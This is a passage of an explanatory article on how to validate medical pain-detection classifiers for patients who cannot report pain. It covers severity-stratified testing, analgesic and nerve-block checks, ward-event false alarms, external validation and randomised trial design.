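Researchers can build an indirect case that a classifier works in patients who cannot report pain. They could start by testing it in patients with the same condition who can. Many people with mild or moderate dementia can rate their pain, as could 18 of the 39 ventilated patients in Shahiri and colleagues' study. Researchers should report accuracy at each level of severity. If recall fell from 75% in mild dementia to 60% in moderate dementia, for example, it would be unwise to assume that it recovers in severe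 dementia. Stable accuracy would make it more plausible that the classifier also works in patients who cannot report pain, though they will always differ from those who can.

A second way to test classifiers is on patients who lose the ability to report pain for only a few days. Someone awaiting major surgery can rate their pain beforehand and again after waking. A classifier that matches both sets of ratings has at least been tested on the same person, although sedation may change the signals during the days when the patient cannot report.

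The classifier's output should also fall when a painkiller takes effect. This test needs no report from the patient, but opioids can also lower the output by directly affecting the heart and breathing. A local nerve block is a cleaner test if the sensors are on another part of the body. Researchers could randomly assign patients to two accepted treatments with different effects on pain and check whether the output differs accordingly. They should also give the painkiller to pain-free patients who need it for another reason, such as sedation. If the output falls just as much in these patients, the classifier is responding to the drug rather than to pain relief.

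The painless events used as controls should come from the ward. Turning a patient in bed, inflating a blood-pressure cuff, a ventilator alarm, a fever and a visit from relatives all change the body's signals, and a nurse needs to know how often each one triggers a false pain alarm. Researchers can measure this most easily in patients who can confirm that the event did not hurt. Breathlessness is an especially important control because it is common in intensive care and very distressing, but is not pain.

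The developers should freeze and publish the classifier's weights, cut-off, signal scaling method and rule for poor recordings before this testing begins. The test should take place in hospitals that contributed nothing to the classifier's development. Ding and colleagues cite a 2018 study of software for detecting pneumonia on X-rays, in which the programs had learned to recognise the hospital an image came from and did not consistently work as well at other hospitals. Pain classifiers could similarly learn to recognise a particular brand of monitor or a local habit of sedation. The results should also count every patient whose signal the software rejects, since a classifier that gives no answer for 44% of assessments cannot replace an observer.

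Only a randomised trial can show whether patients benefit. Staff would see the classifier's output for half the patients and give the others usual care. If 30% of patients had severe pain under usual care and 20% did with the classifier, a trial would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The NOL trials recruited far fewer.

Such a trial would still need an outcome that does not depend on the classifier. Observers who do not know each patient's group could score behaviour, and researchers could count opioid doses, episodes of delirium and days on a ventilator. Patients who recover could describe what they remember, although sedation often removes both the memory and the ability to report. People with severe dementia could not provide even this partial check, so the trial would have to rely on observers and the harms that hospitals can count.
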